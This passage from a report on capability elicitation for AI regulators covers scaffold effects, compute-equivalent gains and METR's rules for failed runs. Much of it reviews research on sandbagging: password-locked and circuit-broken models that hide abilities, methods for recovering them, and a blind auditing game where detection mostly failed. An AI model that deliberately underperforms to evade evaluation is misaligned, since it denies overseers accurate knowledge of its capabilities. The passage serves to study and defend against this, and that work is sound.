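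Results are harder to credit to the model when a harness supplies tools that do part of the work. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model write and run code. Astra built board parsers, search programs and, for one maze game, a program that predicted where moving patrols would go. ARC Prize describes these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter. A regulator would still have to count these results, because someone who wants to misuse a model can also give it a code interpreter.

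### One model before and after

GPT-5.6 Sol shows the largest gain for a single model on a single set of games, based on a comparison of OpenAI's figures with an independent study. On the 25 public games, the model scored 13.3% in the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) ran the same model in Codex with a shell, Python and files that persisted throughout each game. In his best variant, the model finished every level and scored about 99%.

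That is a gain of about 86 points, but some of it may not come from elicitation. Rodionov had worked on these games before and could have adapted his prompts to them. GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the games did, so its training data may have included them. The action limits also differed. Rodionov claims only that his agents have saturated the public set, since he did not test them on unseen games.

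Rodionov's main experiment tested which parts of a scaffold matter by comparing four variants with the same tools. The first kept a written description of how the game worked. The second also had to maintain a program that simulated the game. The third also had to simplify that program regularly, and the fourth also had to check the program's predictions against every recorded move. Rodionov tested them with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at two reasoning settings each. The fourth variant performed best every time, sometimes narrowly, but used considerably more resources. Switching to a stronger model or more reasoning often helped more than switching variants. With GPT-5.5, the first variant did better than the second.

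With only the written description, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting finished every level in 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. Elaborate instructions mattered less as the models improved, but every variant provided files, a shell and Python, which the official harness lacked.

Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, isolated the effect of memory more directly. They started with an ordinary coding agent that already had tools and could write its own notes, then added a log file in which the software recorded every action, the model's plan at the time, and the resulting board. The model could search this log with text commands or its own Python programs. The log raised scores on the public games by 15.7 to 21.0 points for the three models tested, with GPT-5.5 going from 24.0% to 41.2%.

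The researchers then removed tools to see which ones made the log useful. GPT-5.5 scored 23.1% when it could only read the file, 27.2% when it could also search for text, and 38.3% when it could use Python as well. Tools for writing and editing files added the last three points. Limiting the model's context to about a quarter of its usual length did not lower the score, presumably because the log still contained everything.

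Fox and colleagues also report that GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% per attempt, but scored 60.1% when they took its best result on each game over five attempts. The average understates what a determined user could get, as long as that user can recognise a success and failed attempts have few consequences.

*Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from the vendor Strands Agents, reports a larger gain for Claude Opus 5, but the evidence is weaker. It compares the score of a scaffold that uses PRO-LONG's log on 25 games with the model's 30.16% on the official leaderboard, which uses different games. ARC Prize described the public games as easier than the private ones in its March paper, but describes them as harder than the semi-private ones in its current testing policy. The rise from 30% to nearly 100% therefore can't be attributed to the scaffold alone.

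### Why the size of the gain varies

Much of the apparent conflict between METR's and ARC Prize's results arises because METR compared scaffolds that were already competent, whereas ARC Prize started from a deliberately minimal harness. A regulator who measured a model in ReAct would probably gain little by switching to Claude Code, but a score measured in a harness without adequate memory could be wrong by most of the scale.

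Memory also matters less in METR's tasks. A model repairing software leaves its work on the computer and can reopen the files later. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, nothing on the current board may show how a switch behaved 200 moves ago. Fox and colleagues found that their log made little difference in two short games where the board showed nearly everything that mattered. But in a maze game with two linked blocks, the model scored 100% in all five attempts with the log and averaged 34.2% without it. The model had used the log to write its own simulator and search for routes of more than 50 moves.

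A scaffold's effect also depends on how the model was trained. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning over a long conversation, so a harness that discards this reasoning puts them in a situation they rarely saw in training. In preliminary measurements, METR found that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe. An evaluator who uses the same scaffold for every model to be fair may therefore underestimate some models more than others.

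Finally, a scaffold built for one set of tasks may fail on others. The ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tried them on other public games. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with no harness and 97.1% with one developed at Duke University. In another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The foundation concludes that special harnesses are a poor measure of general intelligence. Regulators should also conclude that a score of zero without a harness does not show whether the model could do well with one.

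### o1-preview and the time available for testing

Evaluators may not have a suitable scaffold for a new type of model. METR had this problem in 2024, when it evaluated o1-preview, an early release of OpenAI's first reasoning model. A little work on the scaffold raised the model's scores substantially. Many of the remaining failures looked fixable, and the model's reasoning and planning seemed strong. METR had about ten days for the evaluation and could not state an upper limit on the model's capabilities.

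METR first developed Triframe for o1-preview and later came to see it as suited to reasoning models in general. Its close results in 2026 therefore came after more than a year of experience with such models. The o1-preview evaluation took place before anyone outside OpenAI had that experience. A model with another new design could put evaluators back in the same position.

On ARC-AGI-3, such a problem lasted for months. The foundation released the test in March 2026, and OpenAI published its explanation of the memory problem at the end of July. In the meantime, the leaderboard listed GPT-5.5 at 0.4%. The foundation's staff had read many game records and noticed that the models were confused, but they could not tell from the records alone that the harness was a cause.

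Outside evaluators can ask the developer for help. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on OpenAI's assurance that the company had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify this independently, and even an accurate assurance would cover only what the company had already discovered.

### How much capability remains unused

Researchers disagree about whether current models have much capability left to elicit. Those who think little remains argue that developers have spent far more since GPT-4 on reinforcement learning that trains models to use tools and work through long tasks, which should have brought out most of the capability that was easy to elicit. They also point out that commercial scaffolds have not scored far above simple ones on coding tests, even though the companies building them have every reason to improve them. When today's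 models fail at a difficult bug, they often seem to have misunderstood the code, which no scaffold would fix.

Others think people consistently underestimate how much more can be drawn out of existing models. Companies move to the next model before they have fully explored the last one, and users kept finding new abilities in GPT-3 after its release. On this view, even if nobody can name a missing technique today, that is only weak evidence that none exists, because few people in 2022 could have named the techniques of 2025.

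The sides also differ over which gains to count. A long prompt written by an expert may raise a score mainly by adding the expert's knowledge. Someone who wants to know how capable the model is on its own would discount that gain. A regulator would count it towards reachable capability only if the likely misusers have such expertise.

One proposed way to bound the gap is to assume that, with enough work, a model could reach a level on any task comparable to its level on the tasks developers have trained it on hardest, usually programming. This is cautious about neglected tasks, but it assumes that nobody will find a way to get better programming from the model. It also requires a way to compare levels across fields, and it does not account for a model that deliberately underperforms.

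METR observed that agents able to solve hour-long programming tasks also made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. It takes this as evidence that benchmarks overstate what agents can do in the real world, and treats its time horizons as rough upper limits on practical ability. Researchers who expect large hidden gains would instead attribute the vending-machine failures to how little training and scaffold work has gone into such tasks. METR's interpretation would justify a smaller safety margin for practical tasks, but only as long as the failures persist after a serious attempt to fix the scaffold.

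## Can the gains be put on one scale?

A regulator who wants one safety margin for several abilities has to compare gains on different tests. DeepSeek's R1 scored 41 points higher than V3 on AIME, and METR's work added 8 points to GPT-4's score on agent tasks, but a point on a 30-problem mathematics competition and a point on a mixed set of computer tasks measure different things. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which expresses each improvement as a multiple of training compute. It gives reasonable answers for modest gains on tests where more compute clearly helps, but elsewhere it can be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

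### From points to compute

The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute C, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that a model would need to reach p* without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The developers should have trained all the models compute-optimally, choosing the model size and amount of training text that get the most from the compute. If training the larger models wasted some compute, extra compute looks less useful than it is, and the enhancement looks more useful than it is.

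Step 3 is the difficult one, because nobody trains a huge model just to measure C′. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and worked from other researchers' results. Often they could find only a lower bound, by looking for a small enhanced model that beat a larger ordinary one. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, was fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, so the gain on those tests was more than 20.

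For other enhancements they estimated C′ from the relationship between compute and score. One example comes from mathematics. A model writes many solutions to a problem, and a second model, the verifier, chooses the one it rates highest. Earlier verifiers had learned only from whether the final answer was right, so they could reward bad reasoning that reached the right answer by luck. OpenAI researchers had people check every step of the training solutions and trained a verifier on those judgments. The score rose by 8 points. A model with roughly 200 times the compute, using the older kind of verifier, had scored 72% where the smaller one scored 52%, so 200 times the compute bought 20 points. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, 8 points cost two fifths of that logarithmic distance:

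C′/C = 200^(8/20) ≈ 8

The same calculation works for any test if g is the gain in points and s is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute buys:

C′/C = 10^(g/s)

Here s is about 8.7. Training the new verifier took about 0.001% of the original training compute. That figure excludes the time people spent labelling 800,000 reasoning steps, which would have been about 1,100 hours even at five seconds each.

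### The results from 2023

Davidson and colleagues sorted enhancements into five types. For one example of each type, the table shows the compute used for any fine-tuning, as a share of the original training compute, and the cost of running the enhanced model, as a multiple of the ordinary cost.

| Type | Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
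| Tools | Toolformer | more than 20 on facts, mathematics and questions about dates | about 0.1% | 1× |
| Prompting | Chain of thought: prompting the model to reason step by step | more than 9 on many tests | none | 10× |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches a tree of possible actions | more than 10 on HumanEval, a programming test | none | about 80× |
| Choosing among solutions | A verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | more than 26 on mathematical word problems | about 0.05% | 200× |
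| Data | Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | about 10 on a range of tests | about 2.5% | 1× |

Most of the gains they could estimate were above 5, and some were above 20. Enhancements with larger gains tended to cost more, either as a one-time expense or on every use.

These results come from GPT-3, PaLM and other models available by 2023. Developers have since built several of the techniques into their products. A reasoning model already works step by step when an evaluator tests it, so a regulator could not count the table's factor of 9 as a possible future gain on top of the model's score.

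Even for the older models, some of the figures depended on which family of models supplied the data. The estimate for chain of thought came from Google's PaLM models, some of which Google had trained on too little text for their size. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with Anthropic models that were probably closer to compute-optimal, they got between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. On the remaining test, a set of algebra questions, chain of thought raised the larger model's score by more than ten points, yet the calculation gave 0.05, which would mean that it made the model much worse. That figure is meaningless because the larger of the two ordinary models had scored below the smaller one, so the fitted line sloped downwards.

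### How a gain reaches 1,200,000

The largest figure is for Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on scientific papers, cleaning the text so that the mathematical notation stayed intact. Minerva also used majority voting, generating many solutions and submitting the most common answer. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Davidson and colleagues' fit gave a gain of 1,700 for fine-tuning alone and 1,200,000 for fine-tuning with voting. On GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, the corresponding gains were 5 and 6. Voting therefore seemed to multiply the gain by about 700 on MATH and 1.2 on GSM8K.

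This happens because the formula divides the exponent by s. When extra compute raises test scores only slightly, s is small and the calculated gain is enormous. Halving s squares the gain. A small s is especially misleading near the bottom of a test, because scores usually follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top.

Suppose four models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before, score 2.7%, 8.3%, 23% and 50%. An enhancement lifts the second model from 8.3% to 50%. That matches the fourth model, so the enhancement is equivalent to a 100-fold increase in training compute. But if only the two smallest models exist at the time of the calculation, s is 5.6 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the 41.7-point improvement appears equivalent to an increase of 10^(41.7/5.6), or about 28 million times. This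 estimate is too high because it extends the slow early rise in a straight line, whereas the real curve steepens. Near the top of a test, the curve flattens, so a straight line underestimates the gain.

The PaLM models used for the Minerva fit spanned only a factor of 67 in compute, so a gain of 1,200,000 lies far outside the range of the data. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high and attribute them to the straight-line model. A direct comparison between models doesn't need that line. The smallest Minerva, with 8 billion weights, beat the ordinary PaLM, with 540 billion, on MATH, so fine-tuning was worth more than a 67-fold increase in compute there, with the caveat that PaLM's training was imperfect. This lower bound of 67 is much safer to quote than 1,700.

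A better curve would not help if no amount of compute could match the enhancement. A model without internet access can't book a flight, however large it is, so C′ doesn't exist. This problem affects most scaffolds for agents, including some that matter most for dangerous abilities. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for many scaffolds.

### Later estimates for reasoning training

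Reasoning training is the most important enhancement since that survey. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) estimated its gain by fitting an S-shaped curve to the training compute and scores of OpenAI's conventional models, then using the curve to find how much compute such a model would need to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, the answer was about 9 times the compute for GPT-4o, which was probably o1's starting point. Across three science and mathematics tests and several pairs of models, estimates of this multiple ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value around 10.

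Part of that gain comes from thinking for longer at the time of use. Epoch AI used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended thinking, to separate this part from the effect of training, and found that the two contributed about equally. For a total gain of a factor of 10, each would be worth a factor of roughly 3. Extended thinking also made the model write 10 to 20 times as much text.

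Epoch AI calls its method "quite suspicious" because it had few models to fit, the companies had not confirmed which base models they used, and test questions might have leaked into the training data. The later models on the curve also benefited from better pre-training methods, which makes extra compute look more productive than it was and could make the estimated gain from reasoning too small. DeepSeek's published models might allow a cleaner comparison, but Epoch AI had too few of them to fit a curve. Epoch AI also notes that DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the output of an earlier version of R1, so V3 may already have had some of the gain from reasoning.

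Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that R1's reasoning training used about 20% as much compute as V3's first training run, rather than the roughly 5% that DeepSeek's own figures imply.

These developments have also made training compute a worse measure. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, calculates from OpenAI's published results that matching the benefit of 100 times more compute for answering questions typically takes 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A curve through OpenAI's latest models would have to separate the kinds of compute, which the 2023 method doesn't do.

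### A forecast in compute

Davidson and colleagues suggested that knowing how fast the gains grow would help developers design a safety buffer. Lifland, Becker and Campos (2024) tried to estimate that rate in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, written for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks. They were considering the case where a developer publishes a model's weights or a thief steals them, and the model then becomes more capable every year as people find new enhancements.

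They began with about 20 techniques published between 2020 and 2023 and converted each gain into a guess at the gain on an "average task". For instance, a web-browsing model's 20-fold gain on question answering counted as 8, because question answering was one of five important kinds of task and browsing helped somewhat with others. They then combined techniques of the same type, with a discount for overlap. Few-shot prompting, which shows the model a few solved examples, counted as 26, and chain of thought counted as 3. They gave chain of thought an exponent of 0.5 because it overlaps with few-shot prompting, so the pair counted as 26 × 3^0.5, or 45.

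The last step combined the five types. With the types in order from the largest gain, C₀, to the smallest, C₄, the formula was:

total = C₀ × C₁^0.6 × C₂^0.36 × C₃^0.216 × C₄^0.13

Each exponent in the formula is 0.6 times the one before. By October 2023 the running totals were 169 for data, 161 for choosing among solutions, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolds and 16 for tools. Multiplying these together gives about 860 million, while the formula gives about 45,000.

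The best-fitting line through the totals rose by one order of magnitude a year, so a fixed model would gain as much each year as it would from ten times the training compute. But the rate depended heavily on the choice of 0.6, which Lifland and colleagues call arbitrary. The rate fell to 0.6 orders of magnitude a year (about four times) with 0.3 and rose to 1.6 (about 40 times) with 0.8.

Lifland and colleagues ask readers not to take the estimate too seriously and describe the document as background for experiments they had not yet run. Many inputs were quick guesses, and the running total for data jumps from 30 to 134 with no calculation to explain it. They did not hold the cost of running the enhancements constant, which inflates the trend, and they probably missed many enhancements, which lowers it. They assumed these errors roughly cancelled out.

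They also expected the trend to flatten for any single model. They thought no enhancement could make GPT-2 match GPT-4 at competitive programming, so GPT-2's total gain on that task must stay below the difference in compute between the two models, which is less than a factor of 10,000. Gains that grew tenfold every year would pass that limit within four years.

Other estimates of the annual rate differ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives an informal figure from Anthropic of 3× per year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 16× to 60× per year between 2023 and 2025, including post-training. The MIRI figure measures how quickly developers reduced the compute needed to match an existing level of capability, usually by training new models, so it would overstate how much people could improve one fixed model.

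### Whether separate gains multiply

If gains multiplied, three enhancements each equivalent to 5 times the compute would together be equivalent to 125 times. Davidson and colleagues suspect the real total is usually much lower, because techniques often correct the same mistakes. For example, a verifier has fewer errors to catch if step-by-step reasoning has already removed most arithmetic slips.

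AlphaCode, a programming model that generates many candidate solutions and submits a few, provides some evidence. Its developers added six enhancements one at a time to a version with about a billion weights, and the share of problems solved went from 6.7% to 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and finally 12.2%. Three of the six slightly lowered the score, and the whole set was worth a factor of about 6.

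Lifland and colleagues found one contrary case, in which the combined gain was larger than multiplication predicts. On HotpotQA, a test whose questions require combining several facts, they estimated gains of 4 for ReAct, 400 for LATS and about 1,850 for the two together, compared with a product of 1,600. They had expected LATS to make ReAct redundant. However, their calculation assumed that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the gain, so gains multiply whenever points add. ReAct added 9 points alone and 10 on top of LATS, which put the combined gain slightly above the product. The baseline is also doubtful. Davidson and colleagues derived the factor of 400 as LATS's advantage over ReAct, but Lifland and colleagues treated it as the advantage over a model with neither. Lifland and colleagues say they may have misread the results.

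Neither group had an experiment that applied many enhancements to one model, separately and together, so the discount for overlap is a guess. That discount changes the forecast more than most of the individual gains do.

### A gain on one test

More pre-training tends to improve a model at nearly everything, while an enhancement may help with only one kind of task. A compute-equivalent gain of 10 on a mathematics test therefore doesn't mean that the model matches one trained with ten times the compute in other areas. Toolformer showed no significant improvement in translation even though it had a translation tool. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, had a gain above 3,900 when people rated how well it followed them, which is what its training rewarded, but it had no gain on many standard language tests.

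Training for one ability can even reduce another. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on the same mathematics questions with either short answers or full reasoning. At 7 billion weights, the model trained on full reasoning scored 14 points higher on open-ended mathematics than the one trained on short answers, but 6 points lower on open-ended general tasks. The loss on general tasks was much larger in smaller models and almost disappeared at 14 billion weights.

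Reasoning training in large models has broader effects. Epoch AI compared reasoning models with their conventional counterparts on the benchmarks it tracks and found meaningful gains on all but about 10% of them. But benchmarks tend to cover tasks that are easy to check, and even there the gains were uneven. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that mixes several kinds of thinking, measured the effect of letting models think longer. Moving from the low to the medium setting raised scores on spatial and intuitive tasks by 0.42 logits, enough to turn a 50% chance of success into 60%. Scores on tasks about satisfying constraints rose by 0.17 logits, enough to turn 50% into 54%. For GPT-5.4 Pro, moving from the high to the highest setting added almost nothing.

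Some newer scales do not use compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a statistical method that places models and benchmarks on one scale of ability and difficulty, even if the models never took the same tests. Epoch AI finds that, on its own index of this kind, the best models have improved by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. An evaluator could place one model on such a scale before and after an enhancement without estimating C′. The result would still be an average over many tests, so it could miss a large jump in a single dangerous ability.

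Lifland and colleagues recommend that future work forecast raw scores on tests of the abilities that matter. This would help a regulator who sets a ceiling as a test score, because the margin must then be in points and a forecast in compute has to be converted back using s. A tenfold gain adds about 9 points on the mathematics test with the verifiers. In the example with four models, it adds 6 points to the weakest model's score and 27 to the third's.

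## How do evaluators search for hidden capability, and how well do they succeed?

Evaluators can narrow an elicitation gap before they clear a model by improving its prompts, tools and training and by studying why it fails. It is harder to know when they have found everything, because nobody knows a new model's true ability in advance. Researchers have therefore practised on models whose abilities they had deliberately hidden. In most of these experiments, a little training on correct answers to questions like those in the test restored the ability. Training worked less well when good answers were scarce, or when the model held back on tasks that the training left out.

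### METR's rules for failed runs

METR's 2024 guidelines aim for a score that shows what a model could do with a moderate amount of extra elicitation, without making evaluators do all of that work first. Evaluators begin by fine-tuning the model to follow instructions, use tools and act as an agent. They let it reason step by step and give it a command line and a way to manage tasks too long for it to take in at once. If they have several versions of the model, they use the one that scores highest. They then run it on the practice tasks, which METR calls the development set, and sort the remaining failures by how easily someone could fix them:

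| Kind of failure | Example | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses on ethical grounds, or a bug cuts off the task instructions | Fix the cause and repeat the run, repair the run and continue it, or count it as a success |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Let the failure stand, after trying to fix the problem on the practice tasks |
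| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Correct it like a spurious failure, or fix it on the practice tasks and let any later failures stand |

A failure is spurious if a bug fix, a better scaffold or a little training data would remove it, and if the same fix would work on almost any other task. An attentive person without special knowledge can usually spot such a failure, and the model tends to err in the same direction each time. For example, a model might always assume its task is easier than it is. If it instead sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens a plan will use, the failure is real, because no simple instruction would correct it.

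When there is a trade-off, an easy fix for one task would hurt performance on others. For example, telling the model to check its work less would save tokens on a long task but cause mistakes on tasks where small errors matter.

Evaluators keep working on the practice tasks until they have corrected every spurious failure and dealt with every other major cause of failure. If new causes keep appearing, they may stop after dealing with the five most important.

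How evaluators sort failures can decide whether a model passes. Suppose a regulator clears models that score below 60% on a test of 40 tasks, and a model solves 18 of them (45%). The evaluators judge that five of its 22 failures are spurious, four are trade-offs and 13 are real. Counting the spurious failures as successes raises the score to 57.5%, and the model still passes. Counting the trade-offs as successes too raises it to 67.5%, and the model fails. Counting a refusal as a success may overstate the score, since the model might have made a real mistake later in the run. Fixing the cause and repeating the run is more accurate but takes longer.

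A developer who wants its model cleared has a reason to label failures as real. METR therefore suggests that an outside reviewer read the records of failed runs and check how the evaluators sorted them. Evaluators may not choose which runs to repeat or exclude in order to lower the total score, and METR treats a significant drop after such changes as evidence of gaming. Erratic results, such as scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on the same task, are another warning sign, because the instructions may be ambiguous or the software may be crashing.

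Reading the records also gives evaluators information that a pass rate lacks. According to AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a pass rate alone doesn't show whether more engineering would let a model solve more tasks, or how much each extra unit of effort would add. Evaluators can still miss causes outside the records, as the ARC Prize Foundation's staff did with the memory problem in their own harness.

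At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they calculated covers the gains they expect from further elicitation, scale and time. METR doesn't ask them to rule out every possible improvement, since another team that tried a hundred strategies might find one that produced a large gain within a week.

METR would ideally have someone check these declarations later. Another team could try to beat the score, or researchers could compare the evaluators' projection with how the model eventually performs. Checking many evaluations this way would show regulators how far careful evaluators usually fall short, which they need to know to set a margin.

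When METR published the guidelines, it had not used them in a full evaluation. It also had not confirmed by experiment that the kinds of failure are distinct or that they respond to elicitation as it expected. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

### Models with a known hidden ability

METR also suggests trying the whole procedure on a password-locked model, one trained to act less capable than it is unless the prompt contains a password. If the procedure works, the lock should make no difference to the final score.

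*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between possessing a capability and showing it. A model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt containing a French–English dictionary would not be a reasonable test of whether a model can translate French words, because the dictionary supplies the answers. A capability is hidden from an evaluator who doesn't know any prompt that works.

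To hide a capability on purpose, the researchers fine-tuned a model on two sets of examples. Prompts with the password came with good answers, and prompts without it came with the answers of a much weaker model. The researchers then tried to restore the good performance without using the password. Because they knew the score with the password, they could see how much they had recovered. One way to express this is

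share recovered = (E − L) / (P − L)

where L is the locked model's score, P is its score with the password, and E is its score after elicitation. If a locked model scores 10%, its password raises that to 60%, and fine-tuning raises it to 55%, the evaluators have recovered 90% of the hidden ability.

The main experiments used models with about 7 billion weights from DeepSeek and Mistral. Without the password, most of them imitated a model with about a billion weights. The tasks were writing programs (3,837 problems), solving competition mathematics problems (12,500), explaining what was wrong with code (3,726) and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions on general knowledge (15,439).

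When the model had to write a long answer, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because the model learns little from each short multiple-choice answer. On the code-explanation task, even many reference answers did not bring the model up to the score it got with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues think the model could not imitate those answers well.

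The training also unlocked abilities that it didn't cover. When a model's programming and mathematics abilities were both hidden, training on examples of one improved the other, often even when each subject had its own password. Training on other subjects may therefore restore a hidden one, at least if the developer locked them all in a similar way.

Poor examples limited what training could recover. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained password-locked models on answers written by Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama-7B but often remained far below the scores they reached with the password, however many examples the researchers added. The researchers note that this weakens the conclusions from evaluations such as Anthropic's for Claude 3, which fine-tuned the model on demonstrations by an earlier Claude.

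The researchers also tried reinforcement learning without any good examples, using only whether each answer was correct. In one method, the model wrote 640 answers per round and was trained on the best 64, for 50 rounds. This recovered most of its ability to write and explain code. It worked less well on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a weak model that rarely solved those problems, which left few correct answers to reinforce. DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero had the same limitation.

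Fine-tuning might hide an ability only superficially, which would make these locks unusually easy to undo. To check, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models with 18 million weights from scratch on a toy task of applying simple functions in sequence, and built the lock into some of them from the start. Unlocking those models took two to four times as much data as unlocking models locked afterwards, but still only a small number of examples.

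### Locks that resist elicitation

*The Elicitation Game* tested more methods against a tougher lock. Its researchers built the lock with circuit-breaking, a safety technique that disrupts a model's internal processing when it is about to produce forbidden content. They compared fine-tuning with several cheaper methods:

- Example prompts show the model a few solved questions before the real one.
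- Prefilled answers write the first words of the reply, so that the model continues from a helpful beginning.
- Activation steering adds a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity while it is answering.

On multiple-choice questions about weapons of mass destruction, example prompts and prefilled answers worked fairly well on both the ordinary password-locked model and the circuit-broken one. Combining methods helped, but activation steering failed. Hidden programming ability was much harder to recover. On the circuit-broken model, only fine-tuning brought it back, whether the researchers trained the model on the task or trained it to stop refusing requests. They recommend fine-tuning to evaluators who can do it.

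Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, later tried several methods on the same two kinds of lock, using Mistral models. "Base" in the table means a model without instruction training, and "instruct" means one with it. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Method | Password-locked base | Password-locked instruct | Circuit-broken base | Circuit-broken instruct |
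|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five example answers | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Random noise added to the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Training selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

On the password-locked models, fine-tuning scored about 18 to 34 points lower than five example answers did. Its results also varied widely between runs. Fine-tuning all the weights of the password-locked base model averaged 28.2% over five trials, with a spread of ±17 points, so an evaluator who ran it once could easily have concluded that the model was hiding little. Niyigaba and colleagues used few training examples, which in their general set-up came from MMLU. Training on more examples, closer to what the models were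 hiding, might have worked better.

The last row is Niyigaba and colleagues' own method, which trains only some of the model's attention heads, the parts that decide which earlier words matter for the next one. They compared how strongly the activity of different heads varied together when the model answered honestly and when it held back, then trained only the heads whose links had weakened most. The best method differed from column to column, so an evaluator with time for several methods should run them all and keep the highest score.

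Newer evidence also supports changing a model's internal activity directly. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, studied three models with 7 or 8 billion weights and four kinds of lock. They found that early layers encode the intention to hold back along a single direction in the model's internal activity, and that a later layer uses this signal to determine the answer. Setting that direction, between those two points, to the value it has when the model answers honestly restored the full capability. This succeeded where *The Elicitation Game*'s steering had failed, but it depends on finding the right layers and knowing the honest value. An auditor of an unfamiliar model may not have a reliable example of honest behaviour to copy.

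### A blind test

The researchers in these experiments knew which models were hiding abilities. But in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, a red team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities. A blue team then had to identify those two without knowing how the red team had made any of them.

One of the two, Cedar, had 70 billion weights but imitated an 8-billion-weight model on a wide range of tasks. The other, Oak, deliberately underperformed only on hacking exercises. Two of the three harmless models had strange habits, such as switching between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning. The third was a copy of the 8-billion-weight model with added layers that did nothing.

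In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and was confident that only Cedar, which was holding back, was fit for deployment. Prompts had raised some harmless models' scores as much as those of the models that were holding back, and Cedar's mistakes looked like a weaker model's ordinary mistakes.

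The rules allowed training in the second phase, which lasted 80 person-hours. Training Cedar on a single correct answer raised its scores sharply, and the blue team correctly identified it as hiding capability. Overall, the team classified two of the five models correctly. It missed Oak because it ran out of time to set up training on hacking tasks. Taylor and colleagues later found that training on a single example would have raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 points. Oak's password raised the score by only 13 points, so the example did more than unlock the hidden capability.

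Harmless models also improved with this training. One of them gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions, so the blue team wrongly continued to suspect it. Taylor and colleagues conclude that hidden underperformance is easier to remove than to detect, and recommend that developers train models on the test's own tasks before measuring them. A regulator enforcing a ceiling doesn't need to know why a score rose. A harmless model that gains 10 points from one example had a 10-point elicitation gap, and its clearance should depend on the higher score.

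Training a model not to refuse requests worked on programming tasks in *The Elicitation Game*, but in this experiment it recovered nothing and made most scores worse. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the earlier training succeeded because its material was closer to the test questions.

### How closely artificial hiding resembles the real thing

These experiments may make elicitation look easier than it will be with a model that holds back for its own reasons. A password-locked model can follow a simple rule about when to underperform, but a model's natural reasons for underperforming might depend on its situation in complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained their models to perform well when the password was present, which may have made that ability easier to elicit than a naturally hidden one. Their locked models attempted each task, so reinforcement learning could reward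 the better attempts, but a model that hides an ability naturally might never attempt the dangerous version of a task.

Other differences could make real cases easier to catch. The red team trained Cedar and Oak directly to underperform, so neither needed to plan how to do it. Today's models would probably have to reason about when to hold back and how to make it look natural, and people could read that reasoning. Taylor and colleagues think that models with a clearer understanding of their own deception might also be easier to expose by examining their internal activity.

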